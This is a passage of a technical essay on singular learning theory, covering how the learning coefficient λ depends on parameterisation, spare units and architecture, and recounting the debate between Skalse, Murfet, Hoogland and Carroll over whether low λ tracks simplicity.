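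A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), which has a corner at zero and so has no power series there. For ReLU networks, K is therefore only piecewise analytic, and the theorems do not directly apply. The theorems apply to networks with smooth units such as tanh or GELU, if the other assumptions hold. Pepin Lehalleur thinks the theory could be rebuilt for functions with corners, although doing so would be technically daunting, and says that in practice people ignore the problem.

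Smooth functions can approximate ReLU closely, so Skalse doesn't find its lack of analyticity worrying by itself. He is more concerned about combining this lack with the limit of infinite data. He criticizes the claim that the posterior eventually concentrates on the most singular points, such as the crossing of two valleys, and that we could therefore understand a network by studying a few of them.

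The loss min(w₁², w₂²) supports his concern. Like w₁²w₂², it is zero on both axes, but it has corners where the two squares are equal. It still obeys a volume law with λ = 1/2, but with m = 1. The square within 0.1 of the crossing in both directions contains about 10 per cent of the almost correct weights, however small t is. For w₁²w₂², this share approaches 100 per cent as t shrinks, but very slowly. It is about 55 per cent at t = 10^−8 and reaches 90 per cent only near t = 10^−39. So even with an analytic loss, the crossing would not dominate for any realistic amount of data.

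This weakens arguments that depend on m, but arguments that depend on λ can still hold. In the example with solutions A and B, a difference of 10 in λ was worth 108 nats at n = 50,000, and rounding off a few corners need not change that figure much. The effect in a real network is harder to determine, because there are very many corners and the result depends on how they lie relative to the tolerance 1/n.

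The theorems also assume that n is large, without specifying how large. Sometimes the theoretical λ describes the wrong range of tolerances for the actual n. For example, if K = w⁴ + 0.01w², the second term dominates extremely close to zero, and λ = 1/2. But for tolerances well above 10^−4, the first term dominates and V(t) shrinks roughly as t^(1/4). A learner with far fewer than 10,000 examples would behave more as if λ were 1/4. Pepin Lehalleur makes the general point that applying singular theory to a nearby singular model can give useful predictions at a much smaller n than classical theory. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops versions of the theory for finite n. Murfet regards the usefulness of the large-n formulas for trained networks as an empirical question.

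### The match comes back as λ

λ belongs to a combination of model, truth and prior, so a network has no single learning coefficient. The prior usually matters least. If its density near the truth were 1,000 times lower, the free energy would rise by log 1,000, or about 7 nats, whatever the number of examples. λ stays the same as long as the density is finite and positive at the relevant weights.

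One exception is Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians designed so that results would not depend on how a model is parameterized. Its density is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2. In mixture models, which combine several simple distributions, changing one setting of a common prior can also change λ.

The parameterisation matters much more. Suppose the data are numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean between −1 and 1. One learner has a weight w and uses w as the mean, while another has a weight v and uses v³. Both learners can express the same distributions, with exactly one weight value for each distribution, and both have a uniform prior over their weight.

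For the first learner, λ = 1/2 whatever the true mean. For the second, if the true mean is 0, then K = v⁶/2, so λ = 1/6 and the expected error is a third of the first learner's. If the true mean is 1/8, the right weight is v = 1/2, where v³ has a nonzero slope, so λ = 1/2 again. Someone could favour a mean of 1/8 by using 1/8 + v³ instead.

This example also shows how the theory's results can barely depend on the prior over weights and still depend on a prior over functions. Although v has a uniform prior, v³ lies within s of zero with probability s^(1/3), which is far more than s when s is small. The map from weights to functions therefore concentrates prior probability around one possible truth. Jeffreys' prior would undo this by making the density of v proportional to v², which brings λ back to 1/2.

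Skalse wrote that the theory abstracts away from the parameter–function map. This is true of the theorems' general form, but λ summarises how the map behaves around a particular truth. The theorems give the consequences of a given λ, so to get a prediction for a network, we first have to calculate or estimate λ. The method in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), for example, estimates it without knowledge of the truth.

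The theorems hold for each truth separately. If different truths q occur with probabilities π(q) and the model can reproduce all of them, the average error for large n is about

(1/n) · Σ π(q) · λ(q).

So a learner suits the problems it meets if λ is low for the truths that occur often. We can therefore study whether a network's prior matches the world by asking which truths have low λ, rather than by considering the divergence between two distributions over functions, as before.

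Murfet's reduction of the puzzle has the same structure, but alongside λ it includes L₀, which allows for imperfect models, and ν, which allows for learners that return one posterior draw. A low λ is not enough by itself, because a network that can only output a constant has very few effective parameters but a high L₀ on any interesting task. The theorems also apply to mixture models, hidden Markov models and many other singular models, so an explanation of what is special about neural networks has to come from the values of these three quantities in actual networks.

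## Which symmetries and redundancies make a network degenerate?

Levine notes that λ is below d/2 whenever the solutions form a curve or a surface instead of isolated points. But to explain why a network learns some functions faster than others, λ must be lower for those functions than for the rest. Some freedom to change the parameters without changing the function comes with the architecture, and it lowers λ by about the same amount for almost every function. Other freedom appears only when the network is larger than the function requires.

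### Symmetries of the architecture

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does flipping the signs of all the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh unit that has no bias. A layer of four such units therefore has 4! × 2⁴ = 384 copies of any solution in which all the units differ. The copies lie at separate points, and the loss has the same shape around each of them. They multiply the volume of almost correct weights by 384, which lowers the free energy by about 6 nats but leaves the exponent λ unchanged.

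ReLU units also have a continuous symmetry, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet and colleagues prove that this holds for every hidden unit in a ReLU network of any depth. At most solutions, each unit therefore adds one free direction and lowers λ by 1/2. In a network with 500,000 weights and 1,000 hidden units, this lowers λ only from 250,000 to 249,500 for nearly every function.

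Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies polynomial networks, whose units raise their input to a fixed power, and proves that λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the number of independent rescalings. This requires that, at every solution, any small change to the weights other than a rescaling changes the function to first order. In one example, three separate families of solutions compute the same function, and λ is still 4, half of the eight directions left after the rescalings, because the additional families, like permuted copies, don't affect it.

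λ falls further when the function responds more weakly to some of the remaining directions. For the simplest polynomial network, b·(ax)², Graziani's results give λ = 1/2 for every nonzero target but λ = 1/4 for the zero function. The zero function has a lower λ because it doesn't need the unit at all.

### One tanh unit

The network f(x) = a·tanh(bx) has two weights and no rescaling symmetry. Suppose the inputs are spread over an interval around zero and the outputs have Gaussian noise with variance 1.

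If the true function is zero everywhere, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 reproduces it exactly. For small b, tanh(bx) is close to bx, so K behaves like a²b², up to a constant factor. This is the earlier case of two crossing valleys, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

If the true function is a₀·tanh(b₀x), with a₀ and b₀ both nonzero, only the parameters (a₀, b₀) and (−a₀, −b₀) reproduce it. Changing a alters the curve's height and changing b alters its steepness, so neither change can cancel the other. K therefore curves upwards in both directions, and λ = d/2 = 1.

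The expected error is therefore about 1/(2n) when the true function is zero and 1/n when it is any other tanh curve. With limited data, the difference is less abrupt. If the true function is 0.01·tanh(x) and the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, predicting zero everywhere adds only about 0.000012 nats of error per example. A learner therefore needs roughly 80,000 examples to reliably distinguish this function from zero. Until then, it learns much as if the true function were zero.

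### One spare unit

Now take a network with four tanh units and no biases, f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a₄·tanh(b₄x). It has eight weights. Suppose that the truth needs only three units, with different steepnesses. The network can deal with its spare unit in two ways:

- The spare unit can be dead. Either a₄ = 0 and b₄ is free, or b₄ = 0 and a₄ is free. The other six weights must be right, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. The dead unit contributes another 1/2, as in the one-unit example, so the local λ is 3.5.
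- The spare unit can duplicate a useful one. If b₄ = b₃, only the sum a₃ + a₄ matters, and we can shift height freely from one unit to the other. We can also move b₃ and b₄ apart by a small amount δ while keeping their weighted average right. The function then changes only in proportion to δ², so K rises as δ⁴ and this direction contributes 1/4. The remaining conditions contribute 3, so the local λ is 3.25.

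Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that every critical point of a network (a point where the gradient is zero) produces lines of critical points in the weight space of a network with one more hidden unit. These lines can cause plateaus in training.

The global λ is therefore 3.25. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a general formula that produces both 3.5 and 3.25 as upper bounds. For tanh networks with one input, the smaller of the two matches the exact value from earlier work.

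| Units in the network | Units the truth needs | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A fourth unit always adds two weights, but it raises λ by 1 if it is needed to represent the truth and by only 0.25 if it is spare.

### Many spare units

The saving grows quickly with the number of spare units. Suppose that a network of H tanh units has to learn the zero function. We can write its output as a power series:

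f(x) = (Σ aᵢbᵢ)·x − (1/3)(Σ aᵢbᵢ³)·x³ + (2/15)(Σ aᵢbᵢ⁵)·x⁵ − …

Every coefficient has to be zero. But if the weights are small, the coefficients of high powers are already tiny, so requiring them to be zero rules out little volume.

Kurumadani describes how to calculate the spare units' contribution to 2λ. Each condition contains the spare units' incoming weights raised to some power. We take the conditions in order from the lowest power to the highest, adding up the powers until the total reaches the number of those incoming weights. The contribution is the number of conditions taken, counting a fraction of the last one if only part of its power fits in the total. The contribution can't exceed the number of spare outgoing weights.

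With 100 units, 2λ is the number of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, that add up to 100. The first ten do, so 2λ = 10 and λ = 5, although d/2 is 100. More generally, λ is exactly √H/2 around the all-zero solution whenever the number of units H is a square number, so 10,000 units give a λ of only 50.

The duplicate unit in the width-4 network follows the same rule. Its budget is 1, but the least demanding condition requires 2, because small changes to the useful unit can absorb the effects that require less. The spare unit therefore covers half a condition, which adds 0.25 to λ. In a network with one input, one output and up to nine spare units, duplicating a useful unit gives a bound at least as low as dead units do. With ten or more spare units, the bound from dead units is lower.

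With several inputs, Kurumadani's bound can exceed the exact λ. For a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, the bound is 50 and the exact λ is 37.5 when the true function is zero.

### Exact values for linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. Statisticians call the two-matrix case reduced-rank regression. The network can compute only linear maps, but many different choices of matrices produce the same map. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output, and a linear network whose narrowest layer has r units can compute only maps of rank r or less.

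*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives an exact formula for λ in these networks. The table applies it to networks with ten units in every layer and no biases.

| Matrices | d/2 | λ, zero map | λ, rank 5 | λ, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 3 | 150 | 33.5 | 46 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |
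| 100 | 5,000 | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |

Biases would add 5 to every λ in the table, which is half the number of outputs.

All five networks can compute the same functions. With one matrix, λ is the same for every target. The advantage for low-rank targets appears only when we write the map as a product of several matrices, so it comes entirely from the parameterisation.

Aoyagi writes that λ decreases as the number of layers increases, and counts this among the theoretical reasons why deep linear networks are effective. In the table, λ decreases only for the zero map and the rank-5 map, and it stops falling at ten matrices for the zero map and at five for the rank-5 map. For a map of full rank, λ stays the same even when the number of weights grows a hundredfold.

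*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) expresses Aoyagi's result more simply. For a deep linear network, λ is half the smallest number of independent conditions that define a family of solutions. For example, the product AB of two 10 × 10 matrices is zero if B has rank 5 and A sends all of B's outputs to zero. The first requirement imposes 25 conditions and the second imposes 50, so λ is half of 75, or 37.5, as in the table.

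Deep linear networks are called "mildly singular" for this reason. In other models, λ can be lower than half the number of conditions. For example, seven conditions define each line of solutions in the width-4 tanh network, but λ is 3.25 rather than 3.5.

*From Global to Local* (2025) points out that Aoyagi's value is the minimum over all solutions, so the local λ can be higher at other solutions. If A is zero and B is invertible, AB is zero, but any small change in A changes the product. All 100 entries of A therefore have to be zero, and the local λ is 50. A training run that ended there would have found the zero map, but not one of its most degenerate solutions.

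Exact local values also exist for some nonlinear networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives them for shallow quadratic networks.

### Spare units in ReLU networks

A ReLU unit with one input, max(0, wx + b), has a breakpoint at x = −b/w, where its slope changes. A network with two such units, both with positive w, and no output bias has six parameters. Two directions in parameter space only rescale the units, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The other four determine the two breakpoints and the change of slope at each. If the true function has two such breakpoints, λ is 4/2 = 2.

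If the true function has only one breakpoint, both of the network's breakpoints can sit there, and then only the sum of their slope changes matters. If the breakpoints move apart by δ while the slopes and the average position compensate, the function changes by an amount proportional to δ over a stretch of length δ, so K rises as δ³. This direction contributes 1/3 to λ. The total slope and the average position contribute 1/2 each, so the local λ is 4/3.

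The local λ can be even lower if the spare unit is dead. If the inputs are bounded, the unit's breakpoint can lie outside their range, so that the unit outputs zero for every input. All three of its weights can then move freely within a region, and the local λ is 1, the same as without the spare unit. A tanh unit without a bias has no such region, because its contribution is zero only if its incoming or outgoing weight is exactly zero.

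Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, use dead units to bound the free energy of deep networks. They assume that the truth is a ReLU network and that the learner's network has at least as many layers, with enough units in each. The spare units are dead, and the spare layers pass on the values needed for the output. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the coefficient of log n in the free energy is at most half the number of weights and biases in the truth. For other inputs, the bound has an extra term that grows with the number of spare units in the first hidden layer. The proof doesn't require the loss to be analytic, because it estimates the volume of good weights directly.

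For example, a true network with ten inputs, three hidden units and one output has 37 weights and biases, so the coefficient is at most 18.5, even if the learner's network has millions of weights. But the bound includes a constant that depends on the prior and can grow with the learner's network. In the construction behind the proof, many spare weights need a particular sign. If 1,000 weights each had the right sign with probability 1/2, this would add about 690 nats to the bound, while 18.5·log n is only about 200 nats at n = 50,000. Other solutions may make the constant smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a huge network will learn a small true network quickly from a realistic amount of data.

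Aoyagi calculates λ exactly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the input space into regions. Within each region the same units are active, so the network is linear there. λ is then a sum of the values for linear networks, one for each group of hidden units.

Murfet and colleagues tested numerically whether λ rises with the size of the true network. Their model had two inputs, five hidden ReLU units and 21 weights. The true networks used three, four or five units pointing in evenly spaced directions around a circle. The estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 respectively. They rose as expected, but two of the three had standard deviations of about 0.025, so the differences are hardly larger than the noise.

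The estimates are also surprisingly low. For the truth with five units, subtracting the five rescalings leaves 16 directions, and λ would be 8 if K rose quadratically in all of them. Murfet and colleagues conclude that K does not behave quadratically near the solutions. Alternatively, 1,000 examples may have been too few to show the large-n value, given a prior with a standard deviation of 50 on each weight. The experiment therefore only weakly supports a relationship that the exact results establish much more clearly in simpler networks.

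### Small for which network?

Within a fixed architecture, a true distribution that a smaller network of the same kind could express is usually easier to learn than one that needs every unit. This supports the argument that networks learn data from narrow networks more easily, but the argument still depends on the assumption that such data are common.

Which true functions count as small also depends on the type of unit. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value |x| exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). No finite tanh network can, because its output has no corners. Conversely, one tanh unit computes a tanh curve, but no finite ReLU network can do so exactly, because its output consists of straight pieces. The two architectures can therefore have low λ for different sets of functions.

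## Can a complicated function have a low learning coefficient?

A complicated function can have a low learning coefficient, because λ depends on how the weights encode functions, and a designer can choose an encoding that makes an implausible function easy to learn. Skalse tried to show this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* with a model of polynomials. All the functions he compares have the same λ, so his example doesn't work as described, but a small change fixes it.

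### The polynomial model

The model has 15 parameters and computes polynomials of degree 4 or less:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

A polynomial of degree 4 has only five coefficients, so the model is overparameterised. Its loss is analytic, and the theorems apply if we bound the parameters.

Skalse trains the model on a single data point, with input 1 and output 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. He considers the constant function 1 the best guess, but claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ. We compute x⁴ by setting θ₁ to 1 and the other four products to zero. A product of five parameters is zero if any one of them is zero, and the other four can then take any value. Computing the constant 1 requires the product of five to equal 1, which seems to leave less freedom. Skalse concludes that this learner favours complicated solutions and should generalise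 worse than an ordinary polynomial fit without the spare parameters.

The first version of the post had the parameters in the opposite order, so the coefficient of x⁴ was the product of five parameters. One commenter objected that the constant solution then had 14 degrees of freedom and by far the lowest λ. Skalse agreed that the order was wrong and reversed it. Murfet compared x⁴ with the zero function in the earlier version and wrote that he wasn't sure which had the lower λ without thinking about it more.

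### Every candidate has the same λ

We can answer the question by calculating λ. Suppose the inputs take at least five different values, enough to determine all five coefficients. Then K is zero only if every coefficient is right, and near a solution it is within constant factors of the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. No parameter appears in two coefficients, so we can calculate each coefficient's contribution to λ separately and add them.

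- If a coefficient should be 1, the settings that achieve this form a smooth surface. Moving off the surface changes the product in proportion to the distance, so K rises quadratically. The contribution is 1/2, with multiplicity 1.
- If a coefficient should be 0 and is a product of k parameters, its squared error is the product of their squares. By the earlier rule for products of even powers, which Lin also describes in a web note, the contribution is 1/2 again, but with multiplicity k.

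So λ = 5/2 for every candidate, and only the multiplicity m differs. To find m, we sum each coefficient's multiplicity minus 1, then add 1 to the total. This gives m = 11 for x⁴, 10 for x³, 9 for x², 8 for x and 7 for the constant.

Counting free directions is misleading here because we can't always move in all of them at once. If all five parameters in a product are zero, we can move any one of them without changing the product, but one has to stay at zero while the other four vary. When the product has to equal 1, four parameters can also vary, as long as the fifth compensates. In both cases, the solutions form a set with ten dimensions out of fifteen.

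The multiplicity still has some effect when data are limited. Suppose each parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2. At n = 50,000, the volume of good weights shrinks with an exponent of roughly 2.0 if the truth is x⁴ and 2.2 if it is the constant, instead of 2.5 for both. The learner's expected error is therefore about a tenth lower for x⁴. This advantage disappears slowly as n grows.

In Skalse's actual data set, every input is 1, so K depends only on f(1), the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes this sum in direct proportion, so the solutions form a smooth 14-dimensional surface. λ is therefore 1/2, with m = 1, at every candidate. λ can't distinguish the candidates because they all give the same output for this input.

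### The function prior still favours x⁴

Skalse was nevertheless right about which candidate this learner is more likely to learn. Under the same uniform prior over the parameters, a product of five of them is within 0.01 of zero about 9.6 per cent of the time, but within 0.01 of 1 only about 0.19 per cent of the time. θ₁ is equally likely to be near either value, and the other three coefficients have to be near zero for both candidates. Polynomials whose coefficients are all within 0.01 of those of x⁴ therefore have about 50 times as much prior probability as those equally close to the constant 1. Both groups fit the single data point well, so the odds stay at about 50 to 1 after training.

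This supports Skalse's claim that the parameter–function map can favour an implausible function, but the preference doesn't come from a difference in λ. The theorems describe learning as the amount of data grows, whereas with a single example, the function learned depends almost entirely on the prior over functions.

Skalse adds that the same thing would happen in a polynomial learner with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. This doesn't follow if we continue his pattern of products. The numbers from 1 to 999 add up to 499,500, so 500,000 parameters would give only 999 complete coefficients, and 50,000 data points would determine the polynomial. λ would be about 500, so the expected error would be about 0.01 nats per example, which is quite good. Getting more coefficients than data points would require shorter products, such as 100,000 coefficients made from one to nine parameters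 each.

### Examples in which λ does differ

A model with one parameter is enough to make Skalse's point about λ itself:

f(x) = (1 + θ³)x⁴.

It computes multiples of x⁴, and each multiple corresponds to exactly one value of θ. The cube has the same effect as in the learner that used v³ as the mean of a Gaussian. If the true function is x⁴, the correct θ is 0, where λ = 1/6. If the true function is zero, the correct θ is −1, where λ = 1/2. The expected error for large n is therefore three times as high for the zero function as for x⁴, although few people would call the zero function more complicated.

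The difference in volume is also large. If θ is uniform between −2 and 2, the coefficient has a 5 per cent chance of falling within 0.001 of 1, and about a 0.017 per cent chance of falling within 0.001 of 0.

The same idea repairs Skalse's larger example. Instead of multiplying different parameters, we can use powers of a single parameter for each coefficient:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵.

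A coefficient θᵏ contributes 1/(2k) to λ if its true value is 0, and 1/2 if its true value is 1. The table compares the two models, assuming the inputs determine all the coefficients.

| Truth | λ with products | m with products | λ with powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 2.5 | 11 | 1.14 |
| x³ | 2.5 | 10 | 1.39 |
| x² | 2.5 | 9 | 1.48 |
| x | 2.5 | 8 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.54 |

With powers, λ has exactly the order that Skalse wanted.

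We can also replace x⁴ in the one-parameter model with any fixed function g(x), however long its shortest program is. Even if g is a table of a million random numbers, λ is still 1/6 when the truth is g and 1/2 when the truth is the zero function. This is compatible with the upper bound on the probability of complex functions, because the description of this model has to contain the whole table. The example shows that a low λ need not mean a short program, so any theorem that connects the two has to restrict the model. It doesn't show that λ behaves this way in standard networks, because their descriptions are much shorter than this model's.

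### Murfet's reply

Murfet accepted that such models are possible. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he wrote that we can imagine a learner that needs a lot of information to refine an almost correct version of the zero function and very little to refine an almost correct version of x², even though the zero function seems simpler. He thought the example looks like a problem only if we expect λ to measure the simplicity of a function in itself. λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct version of a function within a particular model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures how much it takes to specify a function from scratch.

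The one-parameter model fits this description. Halving the tolerated error takes a sixth of a bit more information about θ near x⁴ and half a bit near the zero function.

Skalse replied that he knew about the difference and had built the example to demonstrate it. His notion of complexity was even less formal than program length, and was only that some functions look like less plausible guesses than others. He objected to introductions to the theory that treat a low λ as a sign of simplicity and then draw conclusions about generalisation. He added that it is a type error to describe a function as having a low λ, because the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low λ in another.

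Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, found the criticism confusing for a related reason. He argued that the theory does take the parameter–function map into account, because λ depends on it, and that Skalse's example has an unusual λ precisely because its map is unusual. Foré also finds the λ/n result satisfying as a theory of generalisation because it describes the average case, whereas classical capacity bounds describe the worst case. He complained that Skalse faulted the theory for not answering questions the deep learning community cares about, such as how networks trained by SGD behave with finite data.

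Foré is right about λ, but a formula that takes the map as an input doesn't explain why neural networks have good maps.

### Hoogland's reply

Jesse Hoogland, who has written introductions to the theory, argued that the polynomial model is pathological because its symmetries are generic. Doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ leaves the function unchanged everywhere in the parameter space. He argued that the differences between functions come from symmetries that only some weight settings have.

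The calculation largely confirms his diagnosis. The model has ten independent rescalings, which leave five other directions, so λ is 5/2 whatever the truth is. But the symmetries are not quite the same everywhere. The pairs (θ₂, θ₃) with θ₂θ₃ = 1 form a hyperbola, while those with θ₂θ₃ = 0 form two crossing lines, and such crossings cause the differences in m.

Hoogland illustrated a symmetry that matters with a one-input ReLU network, whose output is a chain of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the breakpoint between them is hidden, and we can slide it along the line as far as the next visible breakpoint without changing the function. In the network with two ReLU units discussed earlier, a hidden breakpoint gives a local λ of 3/2, compared with 2 when the function needs both breakpoints. Hoogland expected simpler functions to have more of these local degeneracies, and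 expected the same of programming constructs such as loops and conditional statements.

Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks but said that one can build a parameterisation in which it is false. The model (1 + θ³)x⁴ is an example. It has no symmetries, because each value of θ gives a different function, and its only degenerate solution is x⁴, not the zero function. So ignoring the generic symmetries isn't enough to connect a low λ with simplicity.

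Hoogland also answered the charge of a type error by pointing out that Kolmogorov complexity has the same defect, since it depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine changes K(f) by at most a constant, and he hoped for something similar when one changes the model. He offered what he called a wild conjecture. For two models and a truth q, with learning coefficients λ₁(q) and λ₂(q), there would be a monotonic function h and a constant c such that

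−c < h(λ₁(q)) < h(λ₂(q)) < c.

As written, the conjecture bounds the two values separately, but the analogy with Kolmogorov complexity suggests that he wanted to bound their difference. Skalse asked whether the conjecture was trivially true, because λ has a minimum and maximum within each model. Hoogland suggested requiring h to range over all real numbers, but this doesn't help if the two models are fixed, because λ is still bounded in each.

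The conjecture would be stronger if one constant had to work for all pairs of models, but it would then be false for models that people can design freely. For example, if D coefficients should all be zero, λ is D/2 when each coefficient is a parameter and D/(2k) when each is the k-th power of a parameter. By varying D and k, we can make one λ as large as we like while the other stays fixed, so no h that ranges over all real numbers can keep them within a constant distance. A version limited to standard network architectures might still hold.

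Hoogland compared this hope to universality in physics, where symmetries determine which materials behave alike near a critical point, even if the materials are otherwise very different. If networks were like this, most details of the parameter–function map would not affect what they learn. Skalse doubted this because architectures such as LSTMs (an older design for processing sequences) and transformers generalise in noticeably different ways.

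Hoogland's most ambitious suggestion was that the loss landscape, meaning the loss at every weight setting, might contain all the information we need. Skalse first replied that with infinite data the landscape determines the parameter–function map over the data distribution, but he later withdrew this. If the right answer is always 0, a network that always outputs 1 has the same squared error as one that always outputs −1, so we can't tell from the loss alone which function a weight setting computes.

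### Carroll's reply and the meaning of Occam's razor

Liam Carroll's introductory series, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, presents the trade-off between accuracy and λ as a kind of Occam's razor, and one of his posts is called "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". He thought the polynomial example was pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably correlated in practice. His evidence was a small network in which the posterior gave more weight to a solution with one unit than to a solution with two. But he added that he didn't know enough about Kolmogorov complexity to say much more.

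Skalse agreed with most of this. He called his example artificial and cherry-picked, and wrote that low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that this correlation is an additional assumption about networks and doesn't follow from the theory's general theorems.

They also disagreed about the title. Carroll considered changing "obey" to "can obey", but thought this would hide the main point. Ordinary linear regression can also express simple functions by setting the higher coefficients to zero, but its posterior does not concentrate on them in the same way. Murfet defended the title, arguing that networks satisfy the free energy formula, which generalises the BIC, a standard formal version of Occam's razor. Skalse asked whether his polynomial model would then obey Occam's razor too.

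By that definition it does, and so does (1 + θ³)x⁴. The razor in the free energy formula favours solutions with low λ, whatever functions they compute. For the same reason, Skalse objected to a line in one of Hoogland's posts that linked complex singularities to fewer parameters, fewer parameters to simpler functions, and simpler functions to better generalisation. The λ/n theorem does link complex singularities to better generalisation for a Bayesian learner, but the step from fewer parameters to simpler functions fails in the examples above.

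### What the two sides agreed on

Skalse and Murfet ended up agreeing about the mathematics. Murfet conceded that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well. At the time, he knew of only three groups of results specific to networks: older values of λ for tanh networks, newer bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's forthcoming results for deep linear networks. He considered these far from an answer. Skalse replied that the lack of such an explanation was exactly his criticism, and later added a note to the post directing readers to Murfet's comment.

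Murfet also offered to discuss adding clarifications to the introductory posts with their authors. He thought the theory was mainly useful for understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges during training, which might eventually help explain generalisation. Skalse agreed that the theory could help there. He thought sudden changes would be hard to study through the parameter–function map alone, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the theory gave a good account of double descent or grokking.

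One commenter suggested that a better title would be "My Criticism of SLT Proponents", since Watanabe makes no claims about deep learning in practice. Skalse agreed that he was disputing only how much Watanabe's theorems help us understand deep learning. Hoogland's later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), presented the theory as a starting point for understanding generalisation and developing new tools for interpretability and alignment.

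### Does λ add anything to counting?

A related doubt is whether we need λ at all. A commenter on *distilling singular learning theory* describes a network as a map from strings of bits, each one a setting of the weights, to functions. Many strings can give the same function, just as many arrangements of particles (microstates) can have the same temperature (a macrostate). The commenter asks whether singular learning theory adds anything to what follows from this description. Skalse similarly argues in his post that if we assume the map favours simple functions and that low λ usually goes with simplicity, we no longer need the theory's machinery to explain generalisation.

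In the 15-parameter model, counting is more informative than λ at first, because it gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of x⁴ after one example, while λ is the same for every candidate. But we can't tell from a count at a single tolerance how fast the learner will improve. For example, the basins K = w²/10,000 and K = w⁴ from earlier have equal volumes at a tolerance of 10^−8, but beyond that point the expected error is about twice as high in the first. We would have to repeat the count at smaller and smaller tolerances to find this difference, and λ is the limit of that procedure. Formulas such as Aoyagi's also give λ for networks with thousands of weights, where random draws would almost never land close enough to the target to be counted.

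However, a tiny change to the model can change the exact limit. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* compares asking which singularity controls a task to asking for the polynomial degree of a function. Adding a tiny multiple of x⁵⁰ to a straight line raises its degree from 1 to 50, but the difference is invisible on a graph. Similarly, if we replace the coefficient 1 + θ³ in the one-parameter model with 1 + θ³ + 0.01θ, small changes in θ produce proportional changes in the coefficient at every point, so λ becomes 1/2 for x⁴ as well as for the zero function. But until there are enough data to determine that coefficient to within about 0.001, the learner still improves on x⁴ roughly as if λ were 1/6.

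## When does the learning coefficient track program length?

A designer can give any function a low λ by building that function into the map from weights to functions, as in the model (1 + θ³)g(x). We therefore have to fix the map before we can connect λ with program length. A natural choice is a model whose parameters are the instructions of a program, because every program then has both a length and a λ.

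### Programs as points in a continuous space

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of internal state and symbol being read. Each row specifies the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, right or stay. A universal machine reads such a table from a separate tape and carries out its instructions.

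Tables are discrete, so we can't ask how the volume of almost correct tables shrinks. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) solves this by replacing every entry with a probability distribution. Each time the universal machine reads an entry, it draws a value from that entry's distribution. An ordinary program is the special case in which every entry is certain, and it lies at a corner of the parameter space W. The machine runs for a fixed number of steps, and its final state is the answer. The model p(y | x, w) is the probability that the noisy program w gives the answer y on input x.

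One task is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The table has three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states (accept and reject), so it has six rows. Each row needs two numbers for the distribution over symbols, one for the state and two for the direction. W therefore has 30 dimensions, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 15.

### Short programs have low λ

Suppose the table allows N symbols and M states. Let c be the smallest product of states and symbols that any correct program for the task uses. The length of a program's code is proportional to this product, so c measures the length of the shortest program. Clift and colleagues' theorem is

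λ ≤ ½(M + N)c.

The shortest program never reads the rows for states and symbols it doesn't use, so those rows can contain anything. Each of the c rows it may use has M + N free numbers, and each number adds at most 1/2 to λ.

The factor of 1/2 is correct only if K rises with the square of the probability of a wrong answer. In the original version, the true answers are exact, so K rises in direct proportion to that probability near a correct program. A single number can then add 1 to λ, so the factor appears to need correcting. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) avoids this problem by mixing a little random noise into both the true answers and the model's.

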